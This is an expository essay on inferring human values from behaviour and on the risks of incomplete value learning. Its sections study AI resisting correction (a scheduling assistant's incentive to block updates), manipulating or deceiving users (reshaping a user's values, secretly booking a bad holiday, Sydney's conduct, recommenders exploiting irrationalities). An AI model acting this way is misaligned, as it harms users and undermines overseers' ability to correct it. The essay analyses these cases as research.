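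An observer who ignored temptation would struggle to explain either roundabout route. Someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted the café would have taken the direct road. The observer would have to attribute the detours to random error, or suppose that the person likes long walks or prefers one of two identical shops.

The table also assumes that the person's values are the undiscounted ones. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could argue either that people choose best at a distance, where temptation can't distort their judgement, or that they appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. On the second view, the naive person went into the donut shop because they properly appreciated the value of a donut once they were near it.

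### How people explain the same routes

To infer values from such routes, Evans and colleagues calculate what a person expects from action a in situation s as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts a′ as if their later self will see everything from today's distance, at delay d + 1. A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero when predicting a′, because that is how their later self will see it. Both then choose with some random error. The observer starts with a range of possible values, beliefs, degrees of impatience and levels of self-knowledge, and updates the probability of each combination after watching the person walk.

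Evans and colleagues compared this model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people had seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut stop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer road.

In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and a noodle shop on the map was closed on the day of the longer walk. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of the donut stop and 40 of the longer road. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer donut shop, or might have gone looking for noodles. The model also scored these three kinds of explanation highest. It rated temptation below the other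 two because temptation explains these routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, like the 13 to 30 points above.

In the third experiment, the walker ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer road. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 people agreed. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The reported margin of error on the 54 percent figure is 7 points, so the result doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café, but it does suggest that many people don't just count visits when they judge what someone prefers.

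Agreement with human judgement is also a limited test, because nobody knows the imaginary walker's true values. Evans and colleagues say researchers need another standard. Liu and colleagues later found that people interpret one another as more rational than they really are, which is a further reason to want one.

### Why self-knowledge is hard to observe

An observer who knows exactly how impatient and self-aware someone is may still not know what would be good for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives an example in which buying a gym membership is worth −1 point to a person, exercising is worth −16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. With k at 1 per step, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point before buying. Once they have the membership, exercising counts for the full −16 points and the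 benefit for only 15, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, a sophisticated person doesn't buy it, and a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

A naive person with different values might get 1 point of pleasure from buying a membership, lose 1 point by exercising and get no benefit from the exercise. As before, buying is worth 1 point in advance, and exercising is worth −1 point once they have the membership. If both people are noisily rational with the same β, they buy and exercise equally often. But an adviser who wanted to help them overcome impatience should urge the first to exercise, for a gain of 30 − 16 = 14 points, and leave the second alone.

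The paper proves that such pairs are common. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but makes a different policy optimal under constant-rate discounting, unless both ways of discounting give the next step the same weight. Behaviour in new circumstances can sometimes show which of the two a person has, as it could in the earlier examples of shaping. For example, only the person who enjoys buying memberships would usually buy one from a gym that was about to close.

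Sometimes we cannot learn how impatient people are from the timing of their actions. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone with thirty days to pay a parking fine. The hassle of paying varies from day to day, so the person may put it off because they are impatient or because tomorrow may be easier.

In their example, one person gives the future its full weight, and the other knowingly gives everything after today only 80 percent of its full weight. If the hassle of paying varies from day to day in a different way for each person, their chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't already paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both are just over 73 percent likely to pay, so a rush before the deadline doesn't show that someone procrastinates.

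Heidhues and Strack prove that if a person's chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, an observer can explain the pattern with any degree of impatience by assuming a suitable distribution of hassle. The observer can do this whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive about their own impatience. This is true even if the observer knows the exact chance of finishing each day and correctly assumes that the distribution never changes.

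Researchers often estimate present bias by assuming a convenient distribution of payoffs, but the estimate may result from that assumption. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias and gave the observer the correct average and spread of the payoffs. An observer who assumed a normal distribution concluded that the person gave the future about 82 percent of its proper weight. With an extreme-value distribution, a common choice in economics, the estimate was about 57 percent. Asking the person each day what they would pay to be rid of the task could help, but in this example five days of answers revealed almost nothing. Twenty days of answers gave a close estimate only if the observer already knew the person's long-run discount rate.

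Economists often test self-knowledge by asking people to predict their own behaviour. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, show how a person can pass this test without understanding themselves. Suppose a smoker underestimates their impatience and smokes more than they planned. They look for another explanation and decide that smoking helps them concentrate, or harms them less than it harms others. With these beliefs they expect to keep smoking, so their predictions come true. But they still mispredict their behaviour when circumstances change, for example by expecting to quit once a stressful period at work is over.

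Comparing what people do with what they say can mislead us about their values when they infer those values from their own behaviour. A student who goes to too many parties out of impatience may conclude that parties are great fun, and then go to even more. The student's behaviour and self-report now agree, but only because the report is based on the behaviour. Heidhues and colleagues argue that their theory fits evidence on experienced payday-loan borrowers, who mispredicted how they would respond to new incentives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people who predict their own behaviour well are still naive about their own impatience.

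### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats all these choices as informed will misjudge the person's tastes.

The paper compares two assumptions about such a learner. The weaker one is that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, their behaviour reveals only their favourite option. An observer can do well by treating the latest choice as the favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 point more than the person's own. But if the thrillers run out, the observer doesn't know what to suggest instead.

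The stronger assumption is that the person is noisily rational and that their estimates of what they enjoy approach the truth. An observer can then use their errors to learn how they rank the other options. Suppose β is 1 and a person who has finished learning watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. They like thrillers ln(60/30) = 0.69 points more than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) = 1.10 points more than documentaries. If they chose evenly among the three genres for the first 100 evenings, an observer who counts all their choices would estimate these gaps at 0.64 and 0.90 points after 1,000 evenings. After 10,000 evenings, or about 27 years, the estimates would be 0.69 and 1.08.

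The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks in this way as long as the person's own errors shrink fast enough. But someone who dislikes the first documentary they see may watch so few afterwards that they never discover the good ones. The observer would then correctly infer what the person believes about documentaries but misjudge how much they would enjoy them.

In this model, the person learns the true reward of each option by trying it, but real feelings are harder to interpret. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats pleasure and disgust as evidence about a person's values that can mislead. In its example, someone tastes escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, then feels disgusted on hearing that the dish is ant larvae. Later they reflect that any insect would disgust them, whatever they valued, so they partly discount the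 feeling.

Suppose the person thinks there is an even chance that escamoles conflict with their values. If a conflict would cause disgust 90 percent of the time, and disgust would occur 10 percent of the time without one, feeling disgusted raises the probability of a conflict to 90 percent. But suppose they also have an automatic aversion to insects that would independently cause disgust 80 percent of the time. Disgust is then likely either way (98 percent with a conflict and 82 percent without), so feeling it raises the probability of a conflict only to 54 percent.

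When the person refuses a second helping, an observer therefore learns about the person's current estimate of their own values, which may change by the next meal. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but it was pretty dull" is correcting such an estimate. The essay treats how often people make such remarks as evidence that they have beliefs about their own values and that these beliefs can be wrong.

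### What people expect from the machine

Feedback on a machine's behaviour also depends on what people think the machine can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and safely will prefer the cliff road if they trust the car and the inland road if they don't. An observer who wrongly assumes they trust the car may mistake their preference for the inland road for a dislike of speed.

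In a simpler version, a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one leads to a second decision where the machine wins 10 points if it decides correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. A person who thinks the machine will decide correctly 80 percent of the time expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points from the risky action and recommends it. If the machine decides correctly only 30 percent of the time, it loses an average of 4 points by following this advice.

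Dandekar and colleagues therefore model people as judging each action by how they imagine the machine will behave afterwards. The most useful belief is an accurate one about what the machine will be able to do after training, which may be far from perfect. If someone's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the value implied by that belief, the trained machine does at most δ/(1 − γ) worse than it could have done, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is loose when γ is close to 1, meaning that the future matters a lot. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1 point could lower the machine's performance by up to 100 points.

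They tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. When the machine always moved as intended, feedback from simulated people who knew this led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, the average score was −7.4 with people who knew this and −8.5 with people who assumed perfect control. But when only 10 percent of moves were random, people who assumed perfect control produced a better machine than people who knew the truth.

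Dandekar and colleagues also showed real people a video of a car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers had excluded over 40 percent of the original participants, and used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The study is reasonable evidence that people's beliefs about a machine affect their feedback, but weak evidence about the size of that effect.

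Knowing what someone believes about a machine may not be enough to recover their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the model of the person's beliefs is *complete*. A model is complete if any two sets of values that would lead to the same feedback also imply the same evaluation of what the machine really does.

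Suppose someone rates a cleaning robot from photographs of the living room and believes that it always leaves the bedroom equally tidy. They would give the same ratings whether they valued each tidy room at 5 points or valued only a tidy living room, at 10. If the robot does treat both rooms alike, the difference doesn't matter. But if it learns to tidy only the living room, its work is worth 5 points if they value both rooms and 10 if they value only the living room, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

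### A person with three parts

The walker who sets off for the café and ends up with a donut might have conflicting aims, to eat healthy food and to eat donuts. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mainly on AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, models a person as several parts with different aims. The parts share one picture of the world, and a process combines their aims into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what each part wants, what this process produces, or what a better process would produce.

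Kulveit asks whether people would count as aligned with themselves under the definition of alignment we apply to machines. A person who meets that definition is *self-aligned*. If alignment means taking every part of a person fairly into account, someone who neglects their friends for work isn't self-aligned, even if nobody else interferes with their choices.

Suppose a parent has a free Saturday. They can work towards a promotion, stay on the sofa, or take the children out by a clear road or a jammed one. Three parts of the parent, which care about rest, ambition and family, score the options like this:

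| Option | Rest | Ambition | Family | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Sofa | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Outing, clear road | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Outing, jammed road | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

If the combining rule Σ picks the option with the highest total score, the parent works. If it picks the option with the highest minimum score, to protect the least satisfied part, the parent takes the children out by the clear road. If the parts vote between each pair of options, the sofa beats every other option. An observer who knows all the scores but not the combining rule therefore can't learn which option the parent wants most.

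The observer can still learn that the parent would rather take the clear road than the jammed one, because every part agrees. This assumes only that Σ *respects unanimity*, meaning that it never ranks an option above one that every part prefers to it. The rule could add scores, count votes or let one part decide everything.

It is harder to discover what the parts agree on from behaviour alone. If the parent takes the clear road, the observer learns only that at least one part doesn't prefer the jam. Bernheim and Rangel prove a result that can help. Suppose rest takes over when the parent is exhausted, ambition after a performance review and family when the children are in the room. An observer who sees what the parent chooses from every set of options in each of these conditions can tell whether all three parts prefer the clear road, because they do if and only if the parent never chooses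 the jam over it.

Such a complete record rarely exists in real life. Bernheim and Rangel note that their result doesn't cover people who are biased towards the present, whose conflicting parts are the same person at different times. Someone deciding on Tuesday can't change what they did on Monday, so these parts never face all the same options.

In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman try to infer a person's conflicting parts from their choices. Several sets of conflicting preferences usually explain the same choices, so they describe all the sets that fit and calculate limits on how much better or worse off a change would make the person. Even consistent choices can come from someone with conflicting preferences. A parent who always chooses the option with the highest total across three parts ranks the options as consistently as someone with a single aim, even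 though two of those parts would rather be on the sofa than at work.

### Serving the outcome, the parts or the whole

A machine that serves whatever the combining process produces will neglect the parts that usually lose, and a capable one will also have a reason to change the parts. In Kulveit's example, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant could succeed by making them care less about friends, family, sports and art. With the scores above, work beats the outing by only 1 point. If the assistant persuaded the parent to stop caring about rest and family, work would beat the sofa by 10 points to 4, and the parent would approve of working every Saturday.

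Another approach is to learn what each part wants and replace Σ with a fairer process. A standard bargaining rule multiplies the parts' scores, assuming each part gets zero if they fail to agree. It gives 72 for the outing by the clear road, 48 for the sofa and 30 for work. An assistant that followed this rule would plan an outing for a parent who would otherwise choose to work.

*The self-unalignment problem* gives an extreme example of this, in which someone asks an assistant for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that they stay in the relationship only because they fear living alone, and books somewhere horrible to cause a break-up. The assistant could be right about every part of the person and still override the way they make decisions. It could also have missed something the parts agree on, since they might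 all object to being tricked.

A machine could instead learn a single model of the whole person, including the parts, their picture of the world and how they combine. Such a model might predict the person very well, but its designers would still have to decide how to use it. Kulveit expects that they would usually let the model reason for longer than the person can, which may strengthen some parts more than others. For example, working out what would be best for a tired parent's children in ten years is much harder than working out that the parent wants to sit down. The result could then depend more on which values are easy to compute than on what the person originally wanted.

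A theorem by Andrew Critch shows how this could happen when the parts also disagree about facts. If a machine makes a deal between parties that can't be improved for one without making another worse off, it gives more weight over time to whichever party predicts events better. Suppose two parts start with equal weight, and one gives a 90 percent chance of rain each day while the other gives 50 percent. After ten rainy days, the better forecaster has (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 times, as much weight as the other. Kulveit finds this "somewhat cruel", because a part can lose influence over the person's values by predicting the weather badly.

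These failures are thought experiments, so they don't show how often real assistants would behave this way, but they illustrate that whether a behaviour counts as aligned can depend on how one treats inner conflict. The essay also discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, and the conversation gave him one.

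### Whether reflection would settle the disputes

People have preferences about their own preferences. The parent may wish ambition mattered less to them, and a machine could use that wish to decide how much weight to give each part. *The self-unalignment problem* objects that this only moves the conflict to the wishes themselves, because several combinations of preferences and wishes about them may each be stable.

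In the Saturday example, if all three parts count equally, the parent works, and may come to see themselves as right to weight the parts equally. If family counts double, the outing by the clear road beats work by 19 points to 15, and the parent may be just as content with those priorities. Each version of the parent endorses the weights that produced it, so asking either one would not settle whether the weights are right.

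*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that inconsistent behaviour isn't a mistake if the person identifies with the change in preference behind it. By this standard, someone who happily changes their mind on a walk and decides to have a donut has made no mistake, while someone who feels they gave in to temptation may have. The distinction is less useful when whether a person identifies with the change depends on when they are asked, for example if they endorse eating the donut at lunchtime but disown it by evening.

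Reflection should help most when an inner conflict depends on a factual error. If the parent's ambition makes them want the promotion only because they think it will mean more time with the children, learning the job's actual hours could end the conflict. The escamoles example suggests that people can also learn which of their feelings to discount. But if the parent knows all the facts and still cares about both career and family, further reflection may not produce a single answer.

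Many economists assume that people have true preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises models in which a faulty psychological shell distorts the true preferences of a rational inner agent. These models assume that this agent is rational without explaining its psychology. If there is no such agent, reflection may create a new preference, which could depend on where the person started. Reflection can also go wrong in the way Heidhues and colleagues describe, as when a smoker thinks carefully about why they smoke and reaches a flattering but false explanation.

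More time might help, and Kulveit likes the idea of letting people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected setting. But a machine that could run this process without distorting it would already have to be well aligned. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal that machines should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit thinks it addresses the right problem, but that nobody has specified it precisely enough to train a machine on. A reader of the essay added that people value arguing about values, so a machine should leave decisions about values to them where it can, even if it could predict the outcome.

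An observer can learn from reflection without choosing one ideal form of it. The parent could think about Saturdays when rested and when tired, alone and with friends, considering the career first or the children first. The parent would probably prefer the clear road every time, but the choice between work and an outing might change. A long talk with an ambitious boss may change the parent's mind as much as a quiet week away, so the observer would still have to make another normative assumption about which kinds of reflection count.

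## Whether learning only some values is enough

Every part of the parent in the Saturday example prefers the clear road to the jammed one. An assistant that has learned only this can choose between the two routes. It can't determine whether the family should go out at all, and it may pick the wrong road if the clear one charges a toll, because it hasn't learned how much the parent would pay to avoid a jam.

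An observer can learn some of a person's values without knowing enough to act well on them. Skalse and colleagues proposed that partial knowledge is enough for a task if every reward function that still fits the observed behaviour leads to the same result. Failing to learn a value does no harm if the machine cannot affect it, but more powerful machines affect more of what people care about.

### Helping with what people are already doing

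Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two extremes. An ambitious value learner works out what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person dies. It might spend years on projects the person would never have chosen, if those projects served their ends better. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals and instrumental values behind what the person is doing now. For example, it learns that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without adding new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their plans with very different ones.

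The narrow approach avoids questions that people can't answer consistently themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. People will want resources, a better understanding of the world and control over the machines that work for them, almost whatever their ultimate goals turn out to be. An observer could learn these instrumental goals without settling what the ultimate goals are. Christiano argues that a machine could pursue them with all its ingenuity, so its users wouldn't fall behind their competitors, and whatever it gained would stay under their control. They could decide later how to use those gains, perhaps after a long deliberation in which the machine corrected mistakes in their reasoning.

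Christiano also has doubts about whether narrow value learning is enough, because a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He expects narrow value learning to make advanced AI considerably easier to control, but says nobody understands the connection well.

Shah's essay *What is narrow value learning?* defines a narrow value learner as a machine that behaves as people want within some domain but isn't expected to do so in unfamiliar circumstances. The domain can be as small as choosing someone's food or as large as helping with their life goals. If it covers every possible situation, narrow value learning becomes very similar to ambitious value learning.

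A reader pointed out that Shah counts simple imitation as narrow value learning but Christiano doesn't, since a machine can copy actions without learning any goals. Shah replied that a good enough imitator would have to learn them anyway. Another reader explained how inferring a goal can help. Suppose a cook makes omelettes half the time and soufflés the other half, and a robot can predict each step of an omelette but not of a soufflé. If the robot copies the cook's actions, it makes a mess half the time. If it infers what the cook is trying to achieve, it can tell that an omelette is good enough and make one every time.

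### Why narrow goals may not stay narrow

Critics object that people can infer each other's narrow goals only because they already know a lot about each other's deeper ones. If the only free appointment on Tuesday clashed with a daughter's school concert, a human secretary would ask before booking it, because they know what such concerts mean to parents. In an unfamiliar situation, a machine could hardly judge which of two resources matters more without some idea of what the person will use them for.

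Supporters of the narrow approach accept much of this. They expect the machine to know roughly what people ultimately want, such as staying alive and being happy, and to use this to interpret narrower goals. But they don't think it needs a description of those ultimate goals precise enough to maximise.

A machine may also pursue a narrow goal so effectively that it resists correction. People's instrumental goals change, so the machine needs regular feedback to keep its estimate of them up to date. Suppose a scheduling assistant expects to score 10 points a day by its current estimate, and the person will correct that estimate after the first day. The assistant's behaviour after the correction will be worth only 4 points a day by the old estimate. Over ten days, it expects 10 + 9 × 4 = 46 points if it accepts the correction and 100 if it blocks it, so a machine that maximises points by its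 current estimate would block the correction.

Uncertainty can reduce this incentive. If a machine thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10, the expected value of going ahead is 0, but the expected value of letting the person veto the plan if it is bad is 5. Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that such uncertainty gives a machine a reason to seek supervision. But if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about, the machine may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

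### What happens to the values left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when leaving a value out of a machine's objective does serious damage. They describe the world by the attributes a person cares about and always wants more of. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so reducing one always allows more of another.

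Suppose a household has €10,000. Each €1,000 it spends on holidays or saves is worth 1 point, and each €1,000 of debt subtracts 2 points. A financial assistant has learned that the household values holidays, but nothing about its feelings towards savings or debt.

| Holidays | Savings | Value to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | €6,000 | 10 |
| €10,000 | €0 | 10 |
| €15,000 | €5,000 of debt | 5 |
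| €30,000 | €20,000 of debt | −10 |

The assistant is right that the household likes holidays, and it rates each row as better than the one before. If the bank sets no credit limit, the loss can grow indefinitely.

To state the theorem, let U(s) be the value of a state of the world s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the shared resource is large enough to make s possible. The main condition is that, for every level of value u, the set

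{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this holds, then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, the person ends up at u or worse as long as some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete objectives don't guarantee such losses.

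The theorem doesn't imply that every missing value leads to disaster. For that to happen, there must be a point beyond which the trade is no longer worthwhile, and the machine must be able to go well past it. In the household example, a credit limit of €5,000 would keep the total from falling below 5 points. If each €1,000 of debt took away only 1 point, borrowing for holidays would leave the total at 10 points, however large the debt grew.

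To illustrate the problem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system is designed to increase only revenue and engagement. As it does so, all four quantities may reach 5, which gives the best possible total of 20, and designers who checked the results early would see a clear improvement. But if the system continues, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

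(The loss stops there because the squares make negative amounts use up attention too. It would continue only if reducing diversity and well-being below zero freed up more.)

The assumption of a shared resource also excludes cases where one value supports another. If a household in debt couldn't get a visa to travel, an assistant that optimised only for holidays would have a reason to keep the household out of debt. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values depend on each other in this way. That dependence offers some protection, but only while serving the values the machine has learned requires serving the ones it hasn't.

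### Acting well with an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive several remedies. The simplest is for the machine to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. Any improvement in the included attributes is then an improvement overall. The household's assistant could look for cheaper flights but couldn't touch the savings. In practice, it is hard to stop a machine from changing things that nobody has listed.

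Another remedy is to keep updating the objective. This isn't enough if the machine might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. But if the machine is *efficient*, it reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as necessary. The person can then tell it to improve whichever attribute currently adds the most value per unit of the shared resource, and change the instructions before the gains run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this value per unit the attribute's *sensitivity*. The machine must work slowly enough for the person to keep up, and it must not interfere with the updates.

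Combining the two remedies can lead to the best outcome. At each stage, the machine trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. In the recommendation example, it could begin with revenue at 1 and diversity at 7 and move both to 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with engagement and well-being, raising the total to 20. The machine never needs an objective that covers all four attributes at once, but its supervisor has to notice which ones matter most at each stage.

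### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

A machine may also learn about a person's mistakes while learning their values. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) show how it could use this knowledge against the person. They simulate a system that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones and tries to get the user to watch it to the end.

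Each video has five features that relate to people's preferences, such as its genre and characters, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for what they enjoy and five for which tricks work on them. All the numbers lie between 0 and 1. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the user watches the whole video with probability

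exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² points to them, compared with 0 for whatever else they would have done. The tricks affect whether they watch but not how much they enjoy it. Consider two videos:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance that the user watches | Value if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to their tastes, few effective tricks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Further from their tastes, effective tricks | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

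A system that wants people to watch picks the second video, and a system that wants to please them picks the first.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. When a system knew the users' preferences and irrationalities and was designed only to get its videos watched, users watched them about 77 percent of the time and ended up at about −2.4 points. When an aligned system always chose the video that best matched their preferences, users watched only about 46 percent of the time but ended up at about +3.

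They also tested systems that were designed to get people to watch but started with less information. The system that started with only users' preferences did the least harm, because at first it could attract them only by offering videos they liked. It did more harm as it learned their irrationalities. The system that started with only users' irrationalities exploited them as much as it could at first, then improved as it learned what people liked. Both gradually came to behave like the fully informed system.

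From this and a more general argument, Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before people deploy it without restrictions. Learning what people want also helps a machine predict and manipulate them, so it could become powerful enough to resist further correction while its knowledge of their values is still incomplete. They consider knowledge of people's irrationalities even more dangerous, because a machine that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value to get their cooperation.

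The simulation is better evidence for the warning about irrationalities than for the need for nearly complete knowledge. One system had information about every preference in the model but still left users worse off because it had the wrong goal. Gorman and Armstrong didn't test an aligned system that had information about only some of the preferences.

Their formulas can be used for a rough estimate of how such a system would do. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an aligned recommender would leave users at about +3 if it knew all five preferences, about −2 if it knew four, and about −6 if it knew three. In this model, missing even one preference can therefore do nearly as much harm as pursuing the wrong goal.

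But that result depends on the model counting all five preferences equally and making a video worth watching only if it matches them closely. If the missing preference counted a tenth as much as the others, users would still benefit. They would also benefit from the fully informed system if watching a video were worth 15 − 100Δ_R² points instead of 10 − 100Δ_R². The result also depends on the recommender having to recommend something every day. One that could detect that it was missing an important preference could recommend nothing, which would leave users at zero.

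The warning about irrationalities is a problem for value learning. Several methods discussed earlier learn how people err in order to infer what they want, which gives the machine the knowledge that Gorman and Armstrong fear most. They recommend learning values directly instead. But since behaviour alone can't reveal values, direct learning would have to rely on people's judgements about what they value, and those judgements also contain information about their weaknesses.

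### How fragile value is

Knowing something about every value may still not be enough if that knowledge is slightly wrong. Many AI safety researchers have argued that value is *fragile*, meaning that a future optimised intensely for slightly mistaken values would be worth almost nothing to people.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a machine that has a fixed objective scoring only outcomes and knows its environment well enough to maximise the score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. A less competent machine would do little harm. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange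 the world to achieve it. Limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce useful outcomes.

The proof partly assumes what it needs to establish. Marklund and colleagues assume a world where the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing, which is much of what people mean by fragility. They also assume that nobody changes the objective after seeing what the machine does. The theorem is a good reason not to give a very capable machine a fixed goal in such a world, but it doesn't establish whether our world is like that.

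The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers what happens to a true goal as a machine searches harder for high scores on an approximate one. If very large errors are rare compared with very good outcomes, a high score remains a sign of something good. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and searching harder becomes useless or harmful. A recommender might therefore do well with an objective when choosing from 1,000 videos, but fail with the same objective if the recommender could generate any video.

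Sceptics doubt that small errors in learned values would do so much harm. In the standard examples, someone writes a description of a good future and leaves out something essential, such as consciousness. A person describing a face might similarly forget the nostrils, a mistake that a program trained on photographs of faces seldom makes. The study in which GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices between life stories gives this reply some support but is not conclusive, because a machine that searches for the best possible outcome may find the places where a generally accurate model is wrong.

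The sceptics also ask how quickly AI will gain influence. If one system took over the world suddenly, its mistakes might be permanent. If many systems gained influence gradually, people could correct their mistakes, just as they use laws and social pressure to restrain companies whose goals differ from theirs. The outcome would then depend on whether people could correct mistakes faster than AI systems gained power, which cannot be determined from theorems about perfect optimisation.

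A related view is that rough knowledge of the most important values is enough to avoid the worst outcomes. People's wish to stay alive and their dislike of burns are among the easiest values to learn. One supporter of this view suggests that alien zookeepers who already understood life on Earth could keep most humans alive with a single textbook. The details of what makes people happy would fill a library, but a machine that knew the basics and cared about people could learn the rest, so the main difficulty on this view is making the machine care.

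Learning enough human values to avoid catastrophe may not be enough for a good future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that a future could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still lose most of its potential value through a single flaw. The paper describes a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth. Without noticing anything wrong, such a society might still mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, or fill the future with pleasant experiences when friendship and knowledge mattered more.

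The essay suggests thinking of the value of the future as a product of many factors. If nine out of ten factors are perfect and the tenth is at 10 percent, the product is 10 percent of the maximum, whereas the average would be 91 percent. Choosing between multiplying and averaging is a judgement about what matters, so an observer would have to learn how people's values combine as well as what they are.

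Forethought measures value by the gambles one should accept, and admits that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. The conclusion implies that a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction would be better than being certain of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who rejects that gamble can accept the essay's examples of moral error and still think that rough knowledge of values would get us most of what matters. The zookeeper argument is about survival, so it is compatible with either view.

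### Values as limits and as targets

How much a machine needs to learn about human values also depends on how it uses what it has learned. Suppose it has learned that people want to stay alive. Using this as a *target* could be dangerous, because the machine would choose whatever plan makes people's lives longest, and might keep them indoors to avoid accidents. The same knowledge could be very useful as a *limit*, with the machine rejecting plans that would kill people and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

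In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that limits on a machine's behaviour can tolerate more error than long-term goals can. He accepts for the sake of argument that a long-term goal would have to be almost exactly right before a machine could safely pursue it as hard as possible. But he wants machines that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He compares recognising a picture of a cat with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A machine with a slightly odd concept of a cat may recognise cats well, yet produce something bizarre when it pushes that concept to the extreme.

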